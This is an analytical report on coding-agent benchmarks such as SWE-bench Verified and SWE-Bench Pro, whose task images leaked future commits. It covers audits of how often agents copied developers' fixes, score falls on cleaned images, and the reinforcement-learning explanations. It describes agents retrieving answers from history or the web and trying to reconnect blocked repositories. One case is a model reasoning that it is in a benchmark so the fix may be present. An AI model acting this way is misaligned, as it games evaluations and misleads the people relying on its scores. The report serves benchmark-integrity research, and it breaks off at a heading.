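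The team claimed that so few runs were affected with more confidence than its evidence justified. It had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check the existing trajectories. The claim was still plausible for models of that period, since CAISI found only two successful lookups in its own SWE-bench Verified runs. CAISI did not examine the leaderboard's runs, however, so its finding supports the maintainers' view without confirming it.

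The leak probably went unnoticed for so long because it was visible only in the trajectories, and at the time outsiders had to download them in bulk from the team's cloud storage to read them. After issue 465, the team said it was building a website where anyone could browse and search the trajectories.

### IQuest-Coder-V1

The next prominent case came in January 2026, about four months after the repair. IQuest, a developer of open coding models, published a SWE-bench Verified score for its new IQuest-Coder-V1 family and the trajectories behind it. Readers of the trajectories found that the model had looked up future commits containing fixes. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, IQuest had used outdated task images that still exposed those commits. IQuest then reran the benchmark in the official environment and published a lower score.

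*IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (IQuest Coder Team, 2026) gives the corrected score as 76.2% for a 40-billion-parameter version of the model. The drop from the first score does not isolate the effect of the leak, because a second run uses different images and a model does not solve exactly the same tasks each time.

The IQuest team reports removing overlaps with common benchmarks from its pre-training data and comparing later training data with the benchmarks to catch near-copies. These precautions covered only training data, so they could not have prevented a leak at runtime.

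No public evidence shows that IQuest chose the old images on purpose. Its release of the trajectories suggests that using them was an oversight, because outsiders could not have checked the score if IQuest had published only that.

### The spread to other benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro had the same fault. A user reported it in 2025 as issue 7 in the benchmark's repository. Adams and colleagues encountered it again in 2026, when a model in training at Poolside gained a suspicious number of points over a weekend. They found that the images contained the project's history up to the day it was cloned.

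They then found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. SWE-PolyBench, another multi-language benchmark, was affected only for people who built the images themselves, because its maintainers had cleaned the published images but hadn't corrected the code that generates the build files. SWE-bench Multilingual was affected "to a lesser extent", because its builders had removed the other branches but left tags that could lead to the fix.

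Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found the leak in SWE-bench Multilingual while building *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a benchmark for comparing harnesses, when they inspected its task environments by hand. The image-building code they had used removed later history only from Python repositories. For other languages, it removed the remote but left the local history intact, so an agent could use a pull-request number in the task description to find the commit with the fix.

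The two accounts of SWE-bench Multilingual probably describe the same fault. Removing the remote would explain why Adams and colleagues found the other branches gone but the tags still there. The phrase "to a lesser extent" may understate the problem, since one recent release tag can expose as much history as a branch. After Zheng and colleagues removed the later commits, several of the eight models they tested scored lower and none scored higher.

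The table gives the faults and repairs that these investigators and the SWE-bench team described.

| Benchmark | What the images still contained | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified | Tags and later commits | New images from September 2025; copies of the old ones remain in use |
| SWE-Bench Pro | History up to the date of cloning | Adams and colleagues cleaned their own images and proposed a correction to the benchmark's repository by May 2026 |
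| Multi-SWE-bench | History after the base commit | Adams and colleagues proposed a correction by May 2026 |
| SWE-PolyBench | History after the base commit, in images that users build themselves | Published images clean; build code still faulty in May 2026 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Tags and later commits | Zheng and colleagues removed the commits before each of their standard runs |

Anyone who builds a new benchmark by cloning current projects and resetting them will probably repeat the fault unless they check for it.

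### Why a known flaw persisted

Although issue 465 was public and widely discussed, and the general remedy was clear, Cursor still found agents searching the bundled history for fixes in its 2026 runs. Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, before and after cleaning the images. At least one of their runs therefore used uncleaned images seven months or more after Kahn's report.

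Old images explain much of this. A task image is a saved copy, so correcting the code that built it does not change it. Evaluators have to rebuild the images or download new ones to get the correction.

Evaluators have good reasons to delay rebuilding the images. Epoch AI's engineer noted that building them takes a long time and depends on outside package servers. The build files generally do not fix the versions of a project's dependencies, so two images built from the same files at different times may differ. Some images may stop building as old packages disappear, and Epoch could not build four of the 2,294. Someone who wants to compare a new model with last year's scores will therefore prefer last year's images, which make the comparison more consistent but still contain the leak.

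Evaluators can also have trouble telling an old image from a repaired one. When Epoch released its registry, every image in it had the version label `latest`, so evaluators could not tell from the label which version of SWE-bench's build code produced an image, or whether a copy downloaded months ago was still current. A SWE-bench Verified score published after September 2025 may still be affected by the leak, and readers can judge it only if the evaluator states which images it used or publishes the trajectories.

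Sharing images to save space also makes it harder to remove future state. SWE-bench has 850 Django tasks, whose images are built on only 12 shared ones. Epoch achieved most of its space savings for Django by putting one clone of the project in each shared image for many tasks to use. But these tasks start from different base commits, so the clone must contain the latest of them, which is future state for the tasks that start earlier. Storing a separately trimmed history for each task would avoid this but give up much of the saving.

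According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, its original images came from version 2.1.0 of SWE-bench's code, and Epoch now removes the later commit history each time a container starts. This protects Epoch's runs without rebuilding the images, but the removal has to work every time, and it doesn't protect other people who use the same images with a different harness.

Fixing one copy of a benchmark's build code also does not fix the others. Many evaluators run a benchmark through an adapter, software that converts its tasks for a general harness, instead of using the benchmark's own code. Harbor, a harness for testing agents, had adapters for SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench. Adams and colleagues had to propose corrections to both adapters as well as to the two benchmarks, because correcting only the benchmarks would have left the leaks in Harbor's versions.

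A repair can be incomplete even within one project, as happened with SWE-PolyBench and SWE-bench Multilingual. SWE-PolyBench's published images did not match its build code, so two evaluators could follow the official instructions and run different tests. SWE-bench's code cleaned up Python images but not those for other languages, so finding no later commits in a Python image did not mean that the SWE-bench Multilingual images were clean. It is safer to check every image immediately before the agent starts, regardless of the release notes.

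### Two organisations drop SWE-Bench Pro

In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index and replaced it with DeepSWE, a set of original engineering tasks from the company Datacurve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm removed SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history.

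The change reordered the index's rankings. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points with the GPT-5.5 model and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

Artificial Analysis changed the tasks when it removed the leak, and agents differ in what they are good at, so the new ranking does not separate the effects of the two changes. Codex had plausibly been losing to agents that copied, since Cursor found that Opus 4.8 looked up the upstream fix in more than half of its SWE-Bench Pro trajectories. Rerunning SWE-Bench Pro on clean images would separate the two effects much better.

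In July OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had previously supported as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It objected that many of the tasks were defective, a separate problem from agents seeing later commits.

OpenAI's automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents built on Codex then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 defective tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Five experienced software developers separately reviewed the same cases and found 249 defective, or 34.1%. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases.

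The Decoder reports that some hidden tests rejected working solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. Some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, or pointed the agent in the wrong direction. In a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, the description specified one space where the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

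Removing later commits from the images would not correct that test, so the two faults need separate fixes. They can still reinforce each other, because a leak helps most on tasks that an agent is least likely to pass honestly. In the OpenLibrary task, an agent that copied the reference fix would have produced the two spaces and passed, while an agent that worked from the description would have failed.

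The best scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks, but OpenAI judged 200 of them defective, so the model must have passed at least 56 defective tasks. Some of the tests may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the fix from training, or copied it. Someone would have to check the trajectories of the defective tasks to find out how many passes came from each cause.

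## How often do agents take the fix, and how much does it raise scores?

Evaluators can measure the damage from a leak in two ways. They can check trajectories and count the runs in which the agent found and used the published fix, which shows how often agents retrieve it. They can also run the same model on the same tasks with the leak open and with it closed. The difference in resolve rates is the leak's effect on the score.

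An agent may copy a fix that it could have worked out itself, so the share of its passes that are copied can be much larger than the leak's effect on its score. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, copies the fix on 40 of those 80, and still passes 70 with the leak closed. Half of its passes were copies, but the leak raised its score by only 10 points. If nothing else changed, the agent could have solved 30 of the 40 copied tasks unaided. The share of copied passes indicates how far to trust any one pass as a sign of repair skill, while the effect on the score shows how much the resolve rate overstates what the agent can do alone.

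### How often auditors find retrieval

The highest figures come from Cursor. Jain had a language model audit 731 SWE-Bench Pro trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at "max", its highest effort setting. The agent had web access, and its task images still held later commits. The auditing model read the issue and the whole trajectory without learning whether the run had passed, so the result could not influence its verdict.

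In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later commits in the image. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Finding the fix did not guarantee a pass. Opus 4.8 found the fix online in about 417 runs. It passed about 637 tasks and had found the fix in 63% of those, or about 401. It therefore failed in roughly 16 runs, and possibly more, despite finding the fix online. An agent may copy a fix incompletely or break something else while adapting it.

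Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro runs for answers taken from the commit history. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve flagged more than 12% of the runs it reviewed for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk on DeepSWE gives 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and none for OpenAI's GPT models.

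The two sets of figures would be consistent if the higher ones were shares of passing runs instead of all runs. Anthropic published a pass rate of 53.4% for Opus 4.6. If an agent passed about half its runs, and copied the fix in 12% of all runs and passed each time, it would have copied the fix in about 25% of its passes. But AI Engineer describes its figures as attempts to recover the fix and doesn't give exact denominators, so they are weaker evidence of successful copying than Cursor's.

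Gupta and colleagues counted a run only if it passed and the agent had displayed the exact commit containing the reference fix, so they didn't have to judge what the agent intended. They ran 13 proprietary models five times each on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with internet access off. The share was 5.33% for GPT-5.4, 4.67% for Opus 4.6 and 4.32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no higher than 1.09% for the other ten. Among four open Qwen models, which they tested separately, Qwen3-Coder Next reached 18.11%. These figures are lower bounds, because an agent can also learn the fix from other commits.

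GPT-5.4 had the highest share of the 13 proprietary models here, but Datacurve reported no such behaviour from GPT models. The audits used different harnesses and prompts, and may have covered different versions. A finding that one company's models do not use the history may not hold in another evaluator's set-up.

Lookups were much rarer when Dan and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on their 642 revised SWE-Bench Pro tasks with the network open. The agent contacted a code host in 32 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those. The share of runs that copied a fix from a code host may be lower still, because an agent can contact one without copying a fix.

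Both the models and the tasks differed between the 57% and 5% results, so the drop can't be attributed to the models alone. Dan and colleagues had corrected many instructions that left out requirements or contradicted the tests. An agent with a clear specification may have less reason to search for the developers' fix.

### How far scores fall without the leak

Jain reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness that removed the repository's history and limited network access to package registries. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at max effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 103 tasks. Composer 2.5, Cursor's coding model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, losing about 151 of its 546 passes, more than a quarter. Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

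Scores fell less on SWE-bench Multilingual. The next table lists Cursor's results by model and effort setting, where "xhigh" is between "high" and "max". The last column gives each configuration's rank among the 18 before and after the change.

| Model and effort | Standard harness (%) | Strict harness (%) | Fall (points) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.2 | 8 → 14 |
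| Opus 4.8, medium | 81.87 | 77.84 | 4.0 | 6 → 6 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 83.09 | 79.26 | 3.8 | 5 → 4 |
| Opus 4.8, xhigh | 88.86 | 80.67 | 8.2 | 2 → 2 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 4.7, low | 75.89 | 72.64 | 3.3 | 17 → 17 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | 77.33 | 75.72 | 1.6 | 12 → 9 |
| Opus 4.7, high | 81.42 | 77.75 | 3.7 | 7 → 7 |
| Opus 4.7, xhigh | 83.74 | 78.60 | 5.1 | 4 → 5 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 | 3 → 3 |
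| Opus 4.6, high | 76.11 | 75.22 | 0.9 | 16 → 10 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | 15 → 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 75.30 | 74.20 | 1.1 | 18 → 15 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 77.30 | 74.70 | 2.6 | 13 → 12 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 | 11 → 13 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 76.80 | 73.30 | 3.5 | 14 → 16 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 | 10 → 11 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | 9 → 18 |

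At higher effort, scores often fell more between the standard and strict harnesses, though not at every step. Raising Opus 4.8 from high to max effort appeared to add 8.1 points in the standard harness but only 2.8 in the strict one, so about two thirds of the apparent gain disappeared when the agent could no longer reach the fix. This may be partly because a longer run gives an agent more chances to search.

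Cursor cut off access to the web and the commit history together, so its comparison cannot show how much each contributes. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of the history alone by running agents on the public SWE-Bench Pro images, both as released and with the later commits removed. In both conditions, the working files were the same and the agents had no internet access. The table lists the seven models whose resolve rates fell by more than one point when the commits were removed.

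| Model | Released images (%) | Cleaned images (%) | Fall (points) | Passed after displaying the fixing commit (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | 14.36 | 18.11 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | 6.87 | 4.67 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | 3.66 | 4.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | 3.32 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40 | 49.68 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70 | 45.22 | 1.48 | 1.17 |
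| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57 | 57.45 | 1.12 | 0.00 |

The other ten models' scores changed by less than a point, and three of them scored slightly higher on the cleaned images. Most models gained little or nothing from the leaked history in this harness. An evaluator who tested only one of those ten might have concluded that the leak was harmless.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the effect of the commit history alone, this time on SWE-bench Multilingual. They ran eight models on all 300 tasks before and after removing the later commits. They used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, as the harness throughout, and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. Removing the commits lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points, or 24 tasks, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 points, and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0 points.

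For two models, the studies found different falls in score, and differences in which channels were closed cannot explain the gap. Closing both the web and the history should lower a score at least as much as closing the history alone. Yet Opus 4.6 lost under one point on SWE-Bench Pro when Cursor closed both, and 6.87 points when Gupta and colleagues closed only the history. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.7 lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points in Cursor's runs and 8.0 in those of Zheng and colleagues. The harness and prompt probably affect how often a model looks for the fix, and chance may account for some of the difference, so a fall measured in one set-up is a poor basis for correcting a score from another.

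### How many copied tasks could the agent have solved?

Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8 show both how often it took the fix and how much that affected its score, so they allow a rough answer. The calculation starts from three numbers.

- Passes in the standard harness: 87.1% of 731, or about 637.
- Retrieved passes: 63% of 637, or about 401.
- Net loss in the strict harness: 637 − 534, or about 103.

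If all 103 lost passes were among the 401 in which the agent copied the fix, and no failed task became a pass, then 298 of the 401 (74%) still passed. The agent could therefore probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without copying the fix.

This estimate depends on four assumptions. The audited trajectories must be the ones behind the 87.1% score, or closely resemble them. The auditor must have classified them correctly. The strict harness must block every route to the fix without removing anything else the agent needed. Finally, results must not vary by chance between runs, or the variation must cancel out.

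The last assumption can be written as an equation. Let x be the number of retrieved passes that turned into failures, y the number of other passes that did so, and z the number of failures that turned into passes. Then

x + y − z = 103.

The simple estimate sets y and z to zero, but any equal values give the same answer. Opus 4.8 failed about 94 tasks in the standard harness, so z cannot exceed 94 and x cannot exceed 197. Even then, 204 of the 401 retrieved passes (51%) would remain under the strict harness. x could also be zero if the strict harness caused at least 103 failures among tasks that the agent had solved honestly. That seems unlikely, but the published totals do not rule it out.

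Errors by the auditor also change the surviving share. If the auditor wrongly flagged a quarter of the 401 passes, only about 301 were retrieved, and the share would be 66% instead of 74%.

Dan and colleagues measured the copied tasks directly, so they didn't have to guess y and z. A frontier model had solved 351 tasks by copying the reference fix verbatim from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or 68%. At that rate, Opus 4.8 would have lost about 130 of its 401 retrieved passes, rather than the estimated 103. The two estimates are reasonably close, and they suggest that these models could have solved between two thirds and three quarters of the copied tasks without copying.

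According to Dan and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, another repair of the benchmark, found that with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and, unexpectedly, 15 of its failures became passes. If Opus 4.8 also had 15 failures become passes, and lost none of its honest passes, the surviving share would be 71%.

A weaker model could probably have solved a much smaller share of these tasks without seeing the fix. Qwen3-Coder Next passed 18.11% of tasks after displaying the fixing commit, and its score fell by 14.36 points on the cleaned images. The same subtraction suggests that it could have solved only about a fifth of those tasks alone. The true share may be higher, because the count excludes fixes that the model found in other commits. Opus 4.6's score fell by more than its entire count of direct retrievals, which shows how incomplete the count can be.

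Opus 5, at the opposite extreme, resolved 99.4% of the revised SWE-Bench Pro tasks with the network closed, failing only four. Opening the network could therefore have raised its score by at most 0.6 points, however often it copied the fix. As models approach the top of a benchmark, retrieving fixes can add less to their scores, but each pass obtained that way still provides little evidence of how the agent repairs code.

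### Could something else explain the falls?

Some of the drops in score could be due to chance, since two runs of a model differ even in identical environments. Dan and colleagues ran the open model GLM-5.3 under two harnesses on the same 642 tasks. It solved 15 tasks only under one harness and 21 only under the other, so 36 results changed although the totals differed by just six. Some of those changes may have come from the harness rather than chance.

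Cursor's main result is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. If its two SWE-Bench Pro runs are treated as independent samples of 731 tasks, the 14.1-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The margin for Composer 2.5's 20.7-point fall is about 5 points. On the 300 Multilingual tasks, the margin for a single pair of runs is between 5 and 7 points, which is larger than most of the falls in the table. Jain gives no error bars, so the smaller differences between effort settings are weak evidence individually, but the fact that all 18 scores fell is more persuasive.

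A similar argument supports the result from Zheng and colleagues, who ran each model once in each condition. The 2.0-point fall for Qwen 3.6-flash could easily be noise, but none of the eight models scored higher after the commits were removed. If removing them had no effect, each model would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance that none would rise is about 1 in 256, ignoring ties. Removing the commits therefore very probably lowered scores overall, though the size of each model's fall is uncertain.

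Gupta and colleagues have the most precise comparison, since five runs on 731 tasks give 3,655 trials per model. The margin of error is about 1.6 points for each score, which implies about 2.3 points for the difference between two scores. In their table, only Qwen3-Coder Next, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell by more than that. They reasonably treat the small rises for two Gemini models as ordinary variation, and the small falls for other models may be ordinary variation too.

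Cursor's strict harness also removed online documentation and the project's history from before the base commit, which a developer could legitimately use. Some of the 103 lost passes may have depended on these, so 14.1 points may be too high an estimate of the leak's effect. But agents could still have retrieved some fixes through the package registries, which would make the estimate too low. Nobody can tell from the published scores which error is larger. An extra run that blocked the known sources of the fix but left documentation available would help answer this.

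The history-only comparisons avoid the documentation problem. Gupta and colleagues kept the internet off in both conditions, Zheng and colleagues kept the network blocked, and both teams removed only the history after the base commit. The score drops they found for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are therefore better evidence that the leaked commits themselves raised scores, although they don't measure the effect of retrieving fixes from the web.

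The prompt can greatly change the result. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues went further and told the four Qwen models to examine the project's history before editing. With this instruction, Qwen3.6 27B's score on the same leaking images rose from 51.40% to 66.81%, and the share of tasks the researchers attribute to leaked history rose from 2.60% to 23.14%. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B gained only about 2 points.

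Gupta and colleagues did not report scores for the history instruction on cleaned images in that experiment, so some of the gain may have come from legitimate use of older commits. But attributed leakage rose so much that most of the gain for Qwen3.6 27B probably came from the fix itself. An ordinary instruction to study the project's past can therefore be enough to turn a model's small gap into a large one.

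Cursor has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It trains Composer and has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which Jain prefers partly because its tasks come from repositories that are not public. Evidence against public benchmarks makes CursorBench look better. But Composer 2.5's score fell more than any other model's in the SWE-Bench Pro comparison, and Jain says Cursor does not treat the model's standard score there as reliable. Because this result reflects badly on Composer, Cursor was probably not trying only to promote its model.

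Datacurve also benefits if evaluators leave SWE-Bench Pro for DeepSWE. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, measured the leak while studying their own harness, and Dan and colleagues include staff of Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro. These groups have different interests and used different methods, yet all found agents looking up published fixes. Their agreement makes the basic finding credible, even though no one has independently replicated Cursor's exact figures.

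### What happens to rankings

A leak distorts comparisons because it favours models that search for the fix, so closing it can change the rankings. In Cursor's Multilingual comparison, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last after the leak was closed. Opus 4.6 at max effort rose from fifteenth to eighth, although its score hardly changed, because the configurations above it lost more. The top three kept their places.

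The strict harness also widened some gaps between models and narrowed others. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 led Composer 2.5 by 12.4 points in the standard harness and by 19.0 in the strict one, so the leak had made Composer look closer to Opus 4.8 than it was. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the lead of Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6, both at max effort, shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so about three fifths of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared with the leak.

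In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, Opus 4.6 ranked third of the 13 proprietary models on the released images but eighth on the cleaned ones, which had the later commits removed. It scored almost 3 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the released images and 3 points lower on the cleaned ones. GPT-5.4 lost first place to GPT-5.3 Codex after the cleaning, though their cleaned scores are too close to establish which is better.

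Qwen3-Coder Next moved the most. Its score of 57.75% on the released images would have placed it third among the 13 proprietary models, just ahead of Opus 4.6, but it fell to 43.39% on the cleaned images, which would have placed it below all of them. Qwen's published score is 44.3%, close to the cleaned result, so the developer's evaluation may have been largely free of the leak. A buyer comparing that score with other companies' scores from leaking images would have underrated the model.

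Estimates of progress over time are harder to correct because few evaluators have rerun old and new models under the same restrictions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports a 57-point rise in the best SWE-Bench Pro scores, while the largest fall in Cursor's tests was 20.7 points. Even if retrieval had inflated the latest score by 20.7 points and the earliest not at all, about 36 points of the rise would remain. Retrieval can therefore account for a substantial part of the reported improvement, but probably not most of it.

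## Why do agents look for the fix?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why agents look up fixes that they are supposed to work out. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to, because looking up the answer earns the reward when the environment leaks it. They may be searching the project's history as developers normally do. Or they may look because the instructions don't forbid it.

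More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions. An agent that learned the habit in training should search more as training continues and keep searching even when there is nothing to find. An agent doing normal engineering should make the searches a developer would make. If the cause is a missing rule, adding the rule should end the behaviour.

### How a pass-or-fail reward reinforces lookup

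AI companies train coding agents on tasks much like those in the benchmarks. The model attempts each task several times, tests grade the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in successful runs more likely. Poolside gives the arithmetic for its Laguna coding models in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). A run earns 1 if its patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails, apart from small penalties for faults such as malformed commands. The algorithm then gives run i the score

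A_i = r_i − b_i

where r_i is the run's reward and b_i is the average reward of the other runs on the same task, with longer runs counting for more. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in a run with a positive score and lowers it for a run with a negative score.

Suppose the model attempts the page-count bug eight times, in runs of equal length. Seven honest attempts fail, and in the eighth the model finds the later commit, copies it and passes. The copying run scores 1 − 0 = 1, and each honest run scores 0 − 1/7, or about −0.14. Training therefore strengthens everything the model did in the copying run, including the search command, and weakens what it did in the honest runs. If one honest attempt had also passed, it and the copying run would each have scored 6/7, so both methods earn the same score when both work. Copying becomes more common because it also works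 on tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

Poolside's choice of tasks would strengthen this effect if any of them leaked the fix. It dropped tasks that its starting model always or never solved, and sampled the rest more often the lower their pass rate. The model rarely solves these harder tasks on its own, so copied fixes would make up a larger share of the passes. A leak could even keep a task in the pool that the model can't solve itself, because an occasional copied fix would make it look solvable. The penalty for a failed search is small by comparison, at most 0.05 on the step concerned if the command returns an error.

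Zhang and colleagues saw models take exposed fixes both in early training, where doing so earned rewards, and in benchmark runs. This fits the explanation that training caused the behaviour in benchmark runs, but doesn't show that it did.

### Evidence from training runs

For *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a team at the electronics company Xiaomi trained the open model Qwen3-32B on task images that still contained later commits. The team counted phrases in the trajectories that indicate a search of the whole commit history, and presented the count as evidence that the model tended to earn rewards by looking at future commits. But the count includes searches that found nothing and any made for reasons other than finding the fix. The experiment also used only images that contained later commits, so it can't show how often the model would have searched after the same training on images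 without them.

Poolside's first sign of trouble was a jump in Laguna M.1's score on SWE-Bench Pro. Over one weekend of reinforcement learning, the score rose by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, but scores on other benchmarks didn't jump in the same way. Adams and colleagues don't say whether the 20% means percentage points, so the earlier score was about either 44% or 53%. The finished model averaged 49.2% on cleaned images, and Poolside's review of those runs found no significant cheating. The sudden rise suggests that the model learned during training to use the leak that Adams and colleagues found in the benchmark's images, but they don't say whether the training tasks had the same fault.

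Agents may keep looking for the fix even after the known leak is closed. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says the Qwen team at Alibaba removed remotes, branches and tags from its training repositories. In later stages of reinforcement learning, the model, which still had network access, tried new routes, such as reconnecting the repository to the public original or downloading the history again. The team then blocked commands for reaching the project's public repository, and reports that its manual checks found the behaviour effectively gone.

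The model's new attempts during training would be expected if the reward was teaching it to search. But the Qwen team links them to the model's growing capability, and a more capable model might find more places to look even if looking had never been rewarded. The block also did not permanently remove the tendency. Gupta and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder Next, given images that still held later commits, retrieved the fix more often than any other model they tested. The training block covered the network, whereas these images contained the fix locally.

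### Searching where there is nothing to find

Gui tested whether models still search for an answer when the environment contains none. The 20 tasks came from a private collection: ten from the Linux kernel, five from the video software FFmpeg and five from LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, and eight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax each attempted every task three times. Gui removed all later commits from the repositories and blocked the network. The agents could read files but not edit them.

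On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models tried to look up the fix. The other two tasks were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a type label to an image format. Opus 4.8's only flagged action was querying installed packages while working on FFmpeg's build configuration, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

The figure of 18 is a poor measure of how often models search, because a task was counted if even one of its 24 runs, across all eight models, contained a suspicious command. Even if each run had only a 10% chance of containing one, we would expect about 92% of tasks to be counted. The results for individual models are more informative. The two MiniMax models each tried to find the fix on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code was flagged on those tasks only for the same kind of package query as Opus 4.8's.

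Some of Gui's categories are broad enough to include normal work. Gui excuses package queries on the build task, but flags one MiniMax model for listing installed source code, libraries and headers on a task about a source file's missing headers, even though listing them seems reasonable for that task.

Gui also chose tasks that models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, to study the limit of their ability. The results therefore show what models do when they struggle, and probably overstate how often they look for the fix on ordinary tasks. The read-only environment may also have led agents to look more often, because they couldn't try out a repair. According to Gui, more models looked for the fix on harder tasks. But Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between runs, which is low for tasks that models always fail as well as for easy ones.

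Gui's selection of models has serious gaps. Gui omitted the GPT models because they were incompatible with the harness, and the Qwen models because their developer had not documented which released versions matched those served online. Both families include models that were among those that retrieved the fix most often in the tests by Gupta and colleagues.

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked. The models keep searching even in a sealed environment, which fits that view. But an agent can't know that an environment is sealed until it has looked, so a model that was never rewarded for copying might look too. Xiaomi reported cleaning the images it used to train MiMo-V2-Flash, yet the later MiMo-V2.6-Flash looked for the fix on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Its own training tasks may have leaked, or it may have picked up the habit another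 way. To test Gui's claim, researchers would have to train the same model on leaking and clean versions of the same tasks, then compare how often each version searches in a sealed environment. Gui's study compares finished models, whose training differed in many other ways.

### Opus 4.8 in a sealed and an open environment

Opus 4.8 made no clear attempt to retrieve the fix in any of its 60 runs in Gui's study, but in Cursor's audit, 63% of the same model's passes were retrieved fixes. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If Gui's runs were independent, the true rate of clear attempts would be below about 5%.

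The blocked network can't be the whole explanation, because Gui also counted failed attempts to get online. Cursor's agent also worked at maximum effort, could edit files and had different tasks. The prompt may matter too, since Jain saw more retrieval when agents had instructions to keep working without stopping.

Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in earlier ones, but Cursor's audit of the same model contradicts this. The tendency to search for the fix evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model, so an agent's behaviour in a sealed environment doesn't reliably predict whether it will search in an open one.

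### Where normal engineering stops

Some searches are ordinary steps that a developer might easily take. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes a case from Windows Forms, Microsoft's library for desktop programs. To find out what a particular pull request had been, the agent searched the local history for its number. Such a search becomes a risk when the repository contains future commits, which the evaluator is responsible for keeping out.

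An ordinary search can also turn into copying within a few steps. Adams and colleagues describe an agent working on a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The agent searched the history for related changes that might provide "a reference implementation", found recent commits that addressed its exact problem, and opened one in full to understand "the expected implementation". A developer might have made the same first search, but the fix wouldn't have existed yet. In the jq case, too, the agent took an ordinary step first, trying to reproduce the bug, and then began looking for the developers' fix.

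Normal engineering practice is a much weaker explanation for the longer searches in Gui's study. While working on a timing bug in Linux's network code, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fixing commit might still be present. It looked for unreachable commits, tested the network and searched the disk for another copy of the source before returning to the task. A developer fixing a bug would have no reason to think about how a benchmark was built.

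In another run, a GLM model remembered that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug it was working on. It tried to download their code, confirmed that the connection had failed, and then looked for later commits in the repository. When it couldn't get the existing fix, it worked one out from the code it had. Developers do consult newer versions of a project, so trying to download the code is understandable if nobody has told the agent to repair the bug independently.

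### What happens when the instructions forbid it

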